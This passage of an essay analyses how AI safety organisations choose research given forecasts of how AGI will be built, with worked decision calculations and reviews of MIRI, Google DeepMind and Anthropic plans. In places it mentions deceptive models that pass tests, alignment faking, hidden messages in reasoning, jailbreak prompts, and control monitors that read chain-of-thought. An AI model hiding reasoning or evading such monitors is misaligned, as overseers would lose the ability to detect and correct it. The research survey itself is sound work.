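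He also argued that developers could reach AGI while still confused, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced people with different goals, who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Training could similarly produce a capable system whose goals differ from the ones its developers selected for. On this view, work on capabilities won't supply the missing theory as a by-product, so someone has to develop it deliberately.

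The evidence that such theory helps is thin. MIRI's best-known results include logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares called it a hint about how real AI systems might reason, not a full answer. He acknowledged that most people outside MIRI would probably see its work as only of academic interest, and that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract arguments.

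Part of MIRI's programme in 2018 was a search for new foundations for optimisation that would replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Soares expected an AGI built on principles like today's to be too opaque to align. Research on a replacement helps only if developers adopt the replacement, so it resembles project B combined with an attempt to make path N happen.

In the example, G's advantage over A at $p = 0.6$ is small: A is worth 6.4, or 91 per cent of G's 7. A becomes the better choice if there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that the theory arrives too late or doesn't apply to real systems. The possibility that AIs could finish an incomplete theory improves G's prospects somewhat. MIRI turned towards policy and outreach in 2024, and a reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because researchers seemed very unlikely to solve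 technical alignment fast enough.

### How much a path forecast is worth

The group can also try to learn more about the path before it chooses. The value of information is how much this improves the decision's expected outcome. Suppose again that $p = 0.6$, and that a forecaster will name one of the paths, with an 80 per cent chance of being right whichever path is the real one.

1. Without the forecast, the group chooses G and gets 7.
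2. With perfect foresight, it would choose A on path L and B on path N. It would expect $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 12 = 10.8$, so perfect foresight is worth 3.8.
3. The forecaster names L with probability $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. The probability of L is then $0.48/0.56 \approx 0.857$. A is worth $1 + 9 \times 0.857 \approx 8.71$, so the group chooses A.
4. The forecaster names N with probability 0.44. The probability of N is then $0.32/0.44 \approx 0.727$. B is worth $12 \times 0.727 \approx 8.73$, so the group chooses B.
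5. Overall the group expects $0.56 \times 8.71 + 0.44 \times 8.73 \approx 8.72$. The forecast is worth $8.72 - 7 = 1.72$.

An imperfect forecast can therefore be worth nearly half as much as perfect foresight. But accuracy matters a lot.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Expected result | Worth of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 57% or less (but at least 50%) | 7.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 7.12 | 0.12 |
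| 70% | 7.68 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 8.72 | 1.72 |
| 90% | 9.76 | 2.76 |
| 100% | 10.80 | 3.80 |

A forecaster who is right 57 per cent of the time does slightly better than chance but is no use to the group, which would choose G whatever the forecast. At 60 per cent, the group would act on a forecast of L and ignore a forecast of N. Nobody has predicted the right kind of system often enough to justify assuming 80 per cent, and the failed claims that neural networks would never reason or generalise are a reason for caution.

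The same forecaster is also worth nothing to a group that is already fairly sure the path is L. If $p = 0.9$, L still has a probability of 69 per cent after the forecaster names N. This is above two-thirds, so the group would choose A anyway. The forecast also wouldn't matter if G were worth 9 instead of 7, because G would then beat A and B even after the forecast. Path forecasts are most useful to people who are unsure of the path and don't expect much from general theory. Someone who shares MIRI's view of agent foundations has less reason to seek a forecast.

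### Diminishing returns, switching and work in sequence

So far the group has had to put all its effort into one project. Real research has diminishing returns, since the first few people on a problem usually find the easiest results. Suppose that a fraction $x$ of the group's effort produces $\sqrt{x}$ of a project's worth, so that a quarter of the effort produces half the worth, and that the results of different projects add up. The group then does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the projects' expected worths. At $p = 0.6$, G gets about 43 per cent of the effort, A gets 36 per cent, and B still gets 20 per cent even though it has the lowest expected worth.

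The group now expects 10.6 without a forecast. The 80 per cent forecast adds only about 0.85, half as much as before, because a group that has already spread its work gains less from learning which path is real. This is the best argument in the example for a portfolio, and it applies even more strongly to a whole field than to one group, because a thousandth researcher on language models will probably add less than a tenth researcher on some other design.

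Researchers who switch subjects need months or years to learn the new one, and they may lose colleagues and funding. In the original example, the group gains about 1.7 by leaving G after either forecast, so the forecast is useless if the group would lose more than that by switching. The forecast may also come late. If the group has already done half its work, the forecast can improve only the other half and is worth at most 0.86, before subtracting any losses from switching.

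Some work has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people can't make up for a late start. Suppose B has two stages, and the group will have time for only the second once the forecast arrives. If nobody has done the first stage, the group can still choose A when the forecaster names L, but it has to stay with G when the forecaster names N, so it expects $4.88 + 0.44 \times 7 = 7.96$. With the first stage done, it expects 8.72. Doing the first stage in advance is therefore worth up to 0.76, even though the group would never choose B as a whole at $p = 0.6$. This can justify small, early projects on unlikely paths, as long as later work can't start without them.

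### Which work should come early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained why the same hour of work can be worth much more in one year than in another. His main reason for waiting was "nearsightedness". People see distant problems less clearly, so someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that they worked on the wrong part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

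He named four reasons for starting early:

- **Course setting** means finding out which direction to take. A mistake in direction costs more the longer people follow it.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting skills or influence, which people can then use for longer.
- **Growth** means producing more labour later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well lead to a hundred hours of later work.
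- **Serial depth** is the number of stages that must follow one another, as in building a skyscraper floor by floor. Ord was least sure about this one, since the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

Path forecasting is a form of course setting, so by Ord's argument it should come before most of the research that depends on it. Ord recommended spending the decade to 2024 mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more direct research afterwards. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. That decade is over and his median date is now only 12 years away, so his argument now supports much more direct research than it did then.

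Cotton-Barratt answered Ord in 2015 with a reason to do direct research early even when AI is probably far away. Only people working now can prepare for dangers that come early, while many others will have the chance to work on those that come late. Because of diminishing returns, extra work helps more on a problem that will receive less effort in total. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, he expected the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and one extra researcher-year adds a benefit proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline.

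Cotton-Barratt compared work for a "soon" scenario $S$, with AGI within 20 years, and a "later" scenario $L'$, with AGI in the 50 years after that:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L')} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L')} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L')} \times \frac{r(L')}{r(S)}$$

Here $v$ is the value of a little extra work, $p$ is the probability of the scenario, and $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it. The median estimates he collected from a handful of colleagues were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total effort, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon scenario was about three times as valuable, although the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

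These estimates are rough, and multiplying the most extreme answers to each question gives a range from 0.12 to 153. The result also reverses if extra work now mainly attracts more work later. When total effort on each problem was assumed to grow exponentially, Cotton-Barratt's medians made work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. The two results concern different activities, so direct research should lean towards early scenarios, and recruiting and field-building towards later ones.

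MacAskill and Taylor reach a similar division in what they call a rough research note. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the scenario in which AI research is fully automated by about 2027, while funders have more influence if this happens around 2035, because hiring and training people takes time. They also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because a fast, early transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

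Dates and paths can now go into the same example. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AGI comes early, and that path L has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it comes late. The overall probability of L is still $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, so G looks best. But A is worth 9.1 in the early case and 5.5 in the late one. Let an hour of work now count $w$ times as much in the early case. A then beats G when

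$$0.25w \times 9.1 + 0.75 \times 5.5 > 7(0.25w + 0.75)$$

which is true when $w$ is more than about 2.1. Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and total effort imply $w = 1.5 \times 10 = 15$. The group should then choose safeguards for language models, even though it would have chosen general theory if it had looked only at the overall probability of each path. Betting on the likeliest path can thus be right because early AGI would probably come by that path, and not because the path is likely overall.

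This argument assumes that other people will handle the late case. A reply to *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on which problems can wait, warns against relying on that. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that others will eventually do a hundred times as much work on some question. Early work on it may prove unnecessary, but it keeps about half its expected value, which can be enough to make it worth doing.

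### Whether mapping the barriers helps the people who build AI

All these calculations treat the path and its date as fixed, but publishing a forecast can change both. A good account of what AI lacks helps safety researchers decide what to prepare for, but AI developers can also use it to decide what to work on.

Cremer and Whittlestone concede that their own method could bring advanced AI closer, because experts who discuss milestones and draw the links between them are likely to highlight important projects and improve the field's research roadmap. They conclude that people should use the method with caution, but they expect its benefits to outweigh its risks because the public would get time to debate and influence what is coming. They don't estimate the size of either, and a method that helps public debate doesn't necessarily help safety research.

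Forecasts have sped up a technology before. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling, and the semiconductor industry based its shared roadmaps on this. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't match the predicted rate. Sarma and colleagues, who quote the remark, note that shared expectations could also coordinate safety research and regulation. But chip companies kept to the predicted rate because they would have lost money otherwise, and safety research is under no comparable pressure.

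In the worked example, the group expects 8.72 with the 80 per cent forecast instead of 7 without it. Publishing the forecast would cancel that gain if it brought AGI forward enough to cut the group's working time by a fifth, for example from five years to four. If results fell in proportion, the group would expect about 6.98. Keeping the forecast private avoids this harm, but then other safety researchers can't use it or point out its mistakes.

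In November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research", under which results would stay inside the institute "unless there is an explicit decision to release", as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the 2018 update that staff had earlier "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

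The policy of silence is in some tension with how Soares describes progress in the same update. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later read them and expressed them in a few equations. Soares concludes that a field can build quickly only when researchers pass ideas to one another accurately. Silence makes that harder, so it delays deconfusion among outside safety researchers as well as any help to AI developers.

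Developers may also need little help in finding the barriers. Customers notice when a model forgets what it learned yesterday, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this whether or not safety researchers list memory as a barrier. Naming a barrier in public therefore helps developers much less than explaining how to overcome it. Safety researchers can often do their work knowing only what the barrier is. For instance, they can study how a system's goals might drift as it learns without knowing which learning method developers will choose. But this reply works less well for people who base their research on a detailed forecast of one path, because the details that make the forecast useful for safety are also the ones most likely to help someone build the system.

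As a neuroscientist, Herd developed a theory of how the brain, whose neurons all work at the same time, produces one thought after another. In his theory, the neurons that represent a thought tire as they fire, which lets others take over, and the pattern of the old thought influences what comes next. He at first thought the theory too vague to publish, and later withheld it to avoid speeding up AGI. He now believes that publishing it would have made no difference, because language models have overtaken brain-like approaches. That judgment also depends on a forecast of how AGI will be built. If Byrnes is right that AGI will come from an algorithm like the brain's, Herd's theory could still be one of the missing parts, if it is correct.

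## What laboratories, institutes and funders have based their safety research on

Herd and Byrnes each forecast how someone will build general AI, then work out which safety problems that system would cause. But most safety researchers work for organisations that also sell models, seek grants or try to influence laws. Several of these organisations have published forecasts to justify their research, so we can compare what they expected with what they chose to study, and see what they did when their expectations changed.

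### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind has published the most explicit plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan is for a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper states five assumptions about how developers will build it and explains which research each one supports.

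Shah and colleagues' most important assumption about the path to general AI is that developers will keep building the leading systems within the current paradigm, at least until about 2030. They define this paradigm as general methods of learning and search that use ever more computation and data and become more efficient as algorithms improve, and they include tools and scaffolds in it. A system that learns needs a signal of whether its actions are good, but people may not be able to judge a system more capable than they are. Their plan therefore centres on "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human decides between them.

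Such oversight takes a lot of resources, so the plan adds two kinds of work that take fewer. One is training that concentrates on cases where models fail. The other is monitoring, in which a lightweight system checks everything a model does and passes only the most suspicious cases to better judges.

Shah and colleagues argue that computation, data and algorithms have driven past progress and can plausibly keep growing at the same rates until 2030. A rival method would have to compete with an industry that already has the capital, the chips and a workforce trained in its methods, and they know of no rival close to doing so. Byrnes could accept nearly all of this and still disagree, because he expects a brain-like algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes LLMs.

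They also explain what would follow if they were wrong, and few others state so plainly what observation would undermine their agenda. If progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

Shah and colleagues define the paradigm broadly, though, so the assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks. Their definition covers AlphaGo as well as LLMs, and arguably LeCun's world models too. Their two examples of a different paradigm are programs that hardly learn at all and uploaded human minds. But the plan concentrates on foundation models, meaning large networks trained on broad data, and some of its methods rely on readable reasoning. A future system could therefore fall within the paradigm as they define it and still be a bad fit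 for their safeguards.

They also assume that AI won't stop improving at human level, which is the reason for using AI to oversee AI instead of relying on people alone. In chess, the best program of 2024 had a rating 761 points above the highest any person has reached, which implies it would score about 98.8 per cent against that player.

Shah and colleagues rule out more research because of their view of when AGI might arrive than because of their view of the path to it. They consider the date very uncertain but find 2030 plausible, so they want "anytime" measures that a developer could quickly apply to existing systems. This excludes agent foundations, the basic science of deep learning, and formal methods (using mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification), though they still think these deserve investment as longer-term bets.

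Another assumption is that automated research might accelerate AI progress. The evidence they cite doesn't settle this. One study of computer chess estimated $r$, which measures how easily new ideas come, at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is about one standard error below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. They conclude that safety research will eventually need AI's help to keep pace, but they treat automation as a way to speed up their agenda. They note that OpenAI, by contrast, had made automating alignment research its focus.

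Finally, they assume that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation and research effort, though both may grow so fast that progress looks sudden over time. Their approach can tolerate jumps that are moderate, rare and confined to narrow skills. Smooth progress would let them test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare only for the next few. One study they cite could predict average benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in training computation. That margin is wide for a safety plan, since a model expected to score 60 per cent might score 80.

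### Risks that Google DeepMind left for later

If progress is smooth, researchers can postpone work on a risk until they can see how the relevant ability will develop. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goals that drift as a system reasons and learns during use, which is the main worry for people who expect general AI to come from language models with added memory. They also postponed work on AIs that edit their own weights and on most of the new dangers of superintelligence. They left out harms that arise when many agents or organisations interact and no single one is at fault, although this is the main worry for people who expect general AI to come from many systems.

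Shah and colleagues postponed work on drift for two technical reasons. Models were poor at learning new skills during use, as the ARC-AGI benchmark showed, and the transformer's design limits how much step-by-step computation it can do. Both reasons are weaker now. GPT-6 Astra has almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark, and may have a looped design, which would allow more step-by-step computation. They had recommended monitoring models' ability to learn during use in order to notice when drift became plausible. By that standard, the decision to postpone the work is due for review.

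Google DeepMind's plan against misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in leading models from a few central developers, who can restrict access to them. Citing Drexler, the company's researchers acknowledge that this approach fails if the danger comes from combining components that anyone can reproduce, because a criminal could rebuild the one component that had safeguards. Later in 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and others at the company published the patchwork hypothesis, which starts from almost exactly this possibility. Google DeepMind was therefore studying a path that its main safety plan had set aside.

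The safety team had mostly avoided helping to align Google's current Gemini models, because the work took a lot of effort and the models seemed poor analogies for future dangers. By the summer of 2026, it had changed its mind. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains that the team now expects current models to resemble the ones that will substantially accelerate AI research. On short timelines, near-future Gemini models might do that research themselves. The team therefore created a new area, Deep Alignment, which looks for training methods likely to carry over to later systems and helps put them into Gemini.

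The team's work on written reasoning is also based on a forecast. It expects models to need a chain of thought for the hard tasks that worry it most, so it builds monitors that read the chain of thought. It also prepares for this to change, in which case it would rely on AI control, which treats the model as an untrusted employee and limits what it can do. A key goal of the team's interpretability research is to prepare for models that reason in latent states, and the DiffusionGemma study was part of that preparation.

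Its largest change in interpretability came because a tool was less useful than the team had hoped. In 2024 the team concentrated on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a network's internal activity into features that people can recognise. It tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mainly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Nothing in its account suggests that it had changed its view of the path to general AI.

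### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from a similar forecast. According to the document, logical reasoning, handling images as well as text, fast learning, transferring skills between tasks and long-term memory all seemed like possible "walls" for AI in 2019. By 2023 AI had overcome several of them, and most people at the company had become more confident that rapid progress would continue.

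The forecast was partly quantitative. Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times the computation of GPT-3, and expected the largest training runs to grow about a thousandfold over the next five years. GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the largest runs three years later would have used

$$3 \times 10^{23} \times 50 \times 1000^{3/5} \approx 10^{27}$$

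Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the forecast amount, according to Anthropic's chief architect, though the comparison isn't exact because the forecast was about the largest runs anywhere. Anthropic was broadly right about capabilities but wrong about much of what would produce them. It said it had left algorithmic progress out of the estimate, and algorithmic progress supplied much of the growth.

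Anthropic considered even the near-term behaviour of AI hard to predict, so it spread its research across different assumptions about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, rather than across possible paths to general AI.

| How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic planned to contribute |
|---|---|
| Easy: existing training methods are mostly enough | Faster beneficial uses, and research on misuse, lost jobs and shifts of power |
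| Middling: catastrophe is possible, but a large effort can prevent it | Better training and oversight, and interpretability for the harder cases |
| Nearly impossible | Evidence that safety methods fail, and a public case for stopping |

The company warned that a deceptive model could pass every test, so the hardest case might look like the easiest one until very powerful systems existed. It made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, and justified the bet largely by arguing that this work might let researchers tell the two cases apart.

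Almost all of this research used large language models, and Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs access to the most capable ones. The portfolio therefore covered a range of possibilities for how hard the problem is, but hardly any for the kind of system. If AGI came from a brain-like algorithm, most of the research would become less useful at once. Preparing for the easy case can also conflict with preparing for the hard one, because building leading models to study them does little harm if safety is easy but could be disastrous if it is nearly impossible. Anthropic acknowledged that it faced a difficult trade-off.

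### Anthropic's expectations in 2026

The 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, but the company's thinking had moved towards one path, in which AI builds its successors. In June it described three futures, according to a news report reposted by longform.social (2026). Progress might level off, it might continue but run into bottlenecks elsewhere, or AI might become able to design its own successors. Anthropic distinguished these futures by how AI develops rather than by how hard AI is to align, which was the basis for the three cases in its 2023 statement.

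Anthropic lists its current goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 version, it considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. It expects to have completed most of its goals by then. One is to keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for theft, sabotage and other worrying behaviour by people or models. Another, due in January 2027, is to propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development directly, or to explain why it decided not to.

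The roadmap also shows how expected dates affected particular projects. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a study of running its most sensitive work on isolated networks, preferring to spend the effort on ordinary security improvements. It also said that after early discussions it doubted such networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its doubts were at least partly premature.

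Anthropic's October roadmap has dated targets for security, misuse and policy but no comparable target for alignment, although the company thinks AI research could be automated within months. Anthropic had planned to check systematically that its training matched the written principles for Claude, but an initial check on a sample of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal while it considers which goals would help most. For now, it has committed only to keeping the public version of the principles up to date.

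Anthropic still does alignment research, and much of it follows from the forecast that AI will do AI research. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research has to be automated to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, by searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. It found fixes for all ten that improved the scores without making the models less capable. A better score doesn't prove that a failure is gone, but AI can at least measure its progress on these problems.

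In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic expects a human-level alignment researcher to emerge from many small improvements to present models, so people can adapt their safeguards as they go. Experts could still understand its work, because it would be doing their job. Leike therefore sees the immediate task as building a researcher that people can trust, which can then work out how to align superintelligence. He admits that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge and made little progress. A reader objected that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

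Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being as difficult as the Apollo programme. The company is still uncertain about how hard alignment will be, as it was in 2023, although it has become more definite about the path to general AI.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI has changed its work more drastically than either company. By 2018 it had gone beyond general theory to look for an alternative to today's training methods, because it forecast that an AGI built with them would be too opaque to align. MIRI later acknowledged that this programme, its main research initiative, had "largely failed", according to Longterm Wiki.

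MIRI explained in its newsletter that it turned to policy in 2024 because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut that development down worldwide. MIRI continued some alignment research, but gave priority to policy, communications and research on how to govern AI.

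One of those forecasts compares the speed of safety research with that of AI progress, and the other is about politics. Neither depends on whether AGI will be a language model or a brain-like learner. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar change across the AI safety community. Until about 2023, most people in it thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for a race between companies. After ChatGPT made the public more aware of AI, they put more effort into getting a pause. Alexander supports that change but thinks it has gone too far, because people have stopped preparing for the race to continue.

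No global halt has followed so far, but MIRI's message has reached more people. The book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025 became a bestseller, and a member of Congress held it up in the chamber, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is evidence of some progress in gaining public attention, but much weaker evidence that governments will agree to stop.

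### Joint agendas and funders

Groups that have to agree on priorities tend to avoid choosing a path to general AI. After a conference in April 2025, researchers from several countries drew up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides safety research into assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use. Almost any kind of AI would need all three, so people who disagree about the path can support the same list. But these categories don't help a funder decide how to divide money between language models and other kinds of AI.

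A funder has to choose which paths to general AI to prepare for, even if it never publishes a forecast. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million. Most of the areas were about LLMs, including models that pretend to be aligned during training, hidden messages in written reasoning, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The call also welcomed designs for more transparent networks and new ideas for aligning superintelligence. The selection clearly favours the LLM path, but the list of topics didn't include an estimate of how likely the funder considered that path.

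### How the work is spread

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, is the broadest survey of what safety researchers do. Its compilers went through a year of papers and online posts and collected about 800 links. They call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. The review also omits most unpublished work, which matters particularly for companies.

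By far the largest group in the survey improves the behaviour of current models by training them on judgments of their output. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work on this full-time, mostly in the companies' own training teams, and that most of the industry pays for it. It also lists assumptions that would justify the work, including that LLMs might scale to AGI, that progress is generally smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. These are close to the view that present methods are enough. But Arb Research reconstructed these assumptions itself, and many of these people may simply be making a product behave better.

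The other paths get much less attention. For safer reinforcement learning, which would matter most if AGI were a brain-like learner, the survey lists nine researchers, including Byrnes. The list isn't meant to be complete, but nine is far fewer than 500. Research on groups of agents has some support, including from a foundation devoted to cooperative AI, but Google DeepMind's main plan leaves out most of the harms such groups might cause. Automated research, however, gets considerable attention at Anthropic.

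The most surprising gap is in safety research on language models that keep learning. The safety problems would arise on a path close to the present one, and a belief that AGI will be something other than a language model can't explain the neglect. In 2025 Google DeepMind postponed work on the problem of drifting goals, and Shah and Farquhar's summary a year later describes no project on it. Herd and his co-authors at Aether study the problem directly, but they are a small group.

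Arb Research labels many lines of safety research by whether they are meant for an average, a pessimistic or a worst case. It doesn't sort the field by path to general AI either. Like Anthropic in 2023, it asks how difficult the problem might be more often than what kind of system will cause it.

### Forecasts compared with models, money and skills

A less flattering explanation is that researchers study whatever models they have, using the money and skills available, and add a forecast afterwards. There is some evidence for this at OpenAI, where Arb Research found no public alignment agenda in 2025. Arb also quotes Sam Altman's remark that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Shah and colleagues argue that a rival paradigm would lack money and trained people, and their argument applies to safety research too. Someone who knows transformers can experiment on one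 now, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI.

A laboratory can also change its safety plans for reasons other than its forecast. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Fortune (2026) reports that a later overhaul left the company much less constrained by its own rules. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. The company hadn't become less worried about rapid progress, so competition explains this change better than a new forecast would.

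It is difficult to tell whether forecasts or access to models explain a group's choice of research, because both usually predict the same work. Someone who expects AGI to be a language model should study language models, and so will someone who merely has access to them. Cases in which only one of the two changed are more informative. Google DeepMind's safety team had access to Gemini for years but did little work on aligning it until the team expected current models to resemble the important future ones. This suggests that the forecast drove the change, although the team was also becoming more involved in Google's products at the time. The results of the team's experiments were enough to explain why it gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders.

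MIRI's turn to policy is harder to explain by convenience, because it meant prioritising work that needed different skills from those MIRI had spent years developing. But its research programme had failed, so it would have had to change in some way whatever it thought about governments.

The documents can show whether an agenda fits a forecast, and sometimes what would make its supporters reconsider. They are much weaker evidence of why a group chose the agenda. Google DeepMind's team was already working on interpretability when it published its five assumptions, so the published assumptions can't have been the original reason for that work. A company's stated plan may also differ from the one it follows. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then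 pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If CA23 is right, a forecast about competitors matters more to the plan than one about architecture.

Byrnes is the clearest example of someone who follows a forecast even though it leads away from the available models. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, he repeats the previous year's account of the danger with minor updates and says that it has been basically the same since 2019. He kept working on brain-like AGI while LLMs improved enormously, so convenience is a poor explanation for his agenda. But because his forecast has hardly changed, his work isn't evidence of how readily researchers change direction when their forecasts change.
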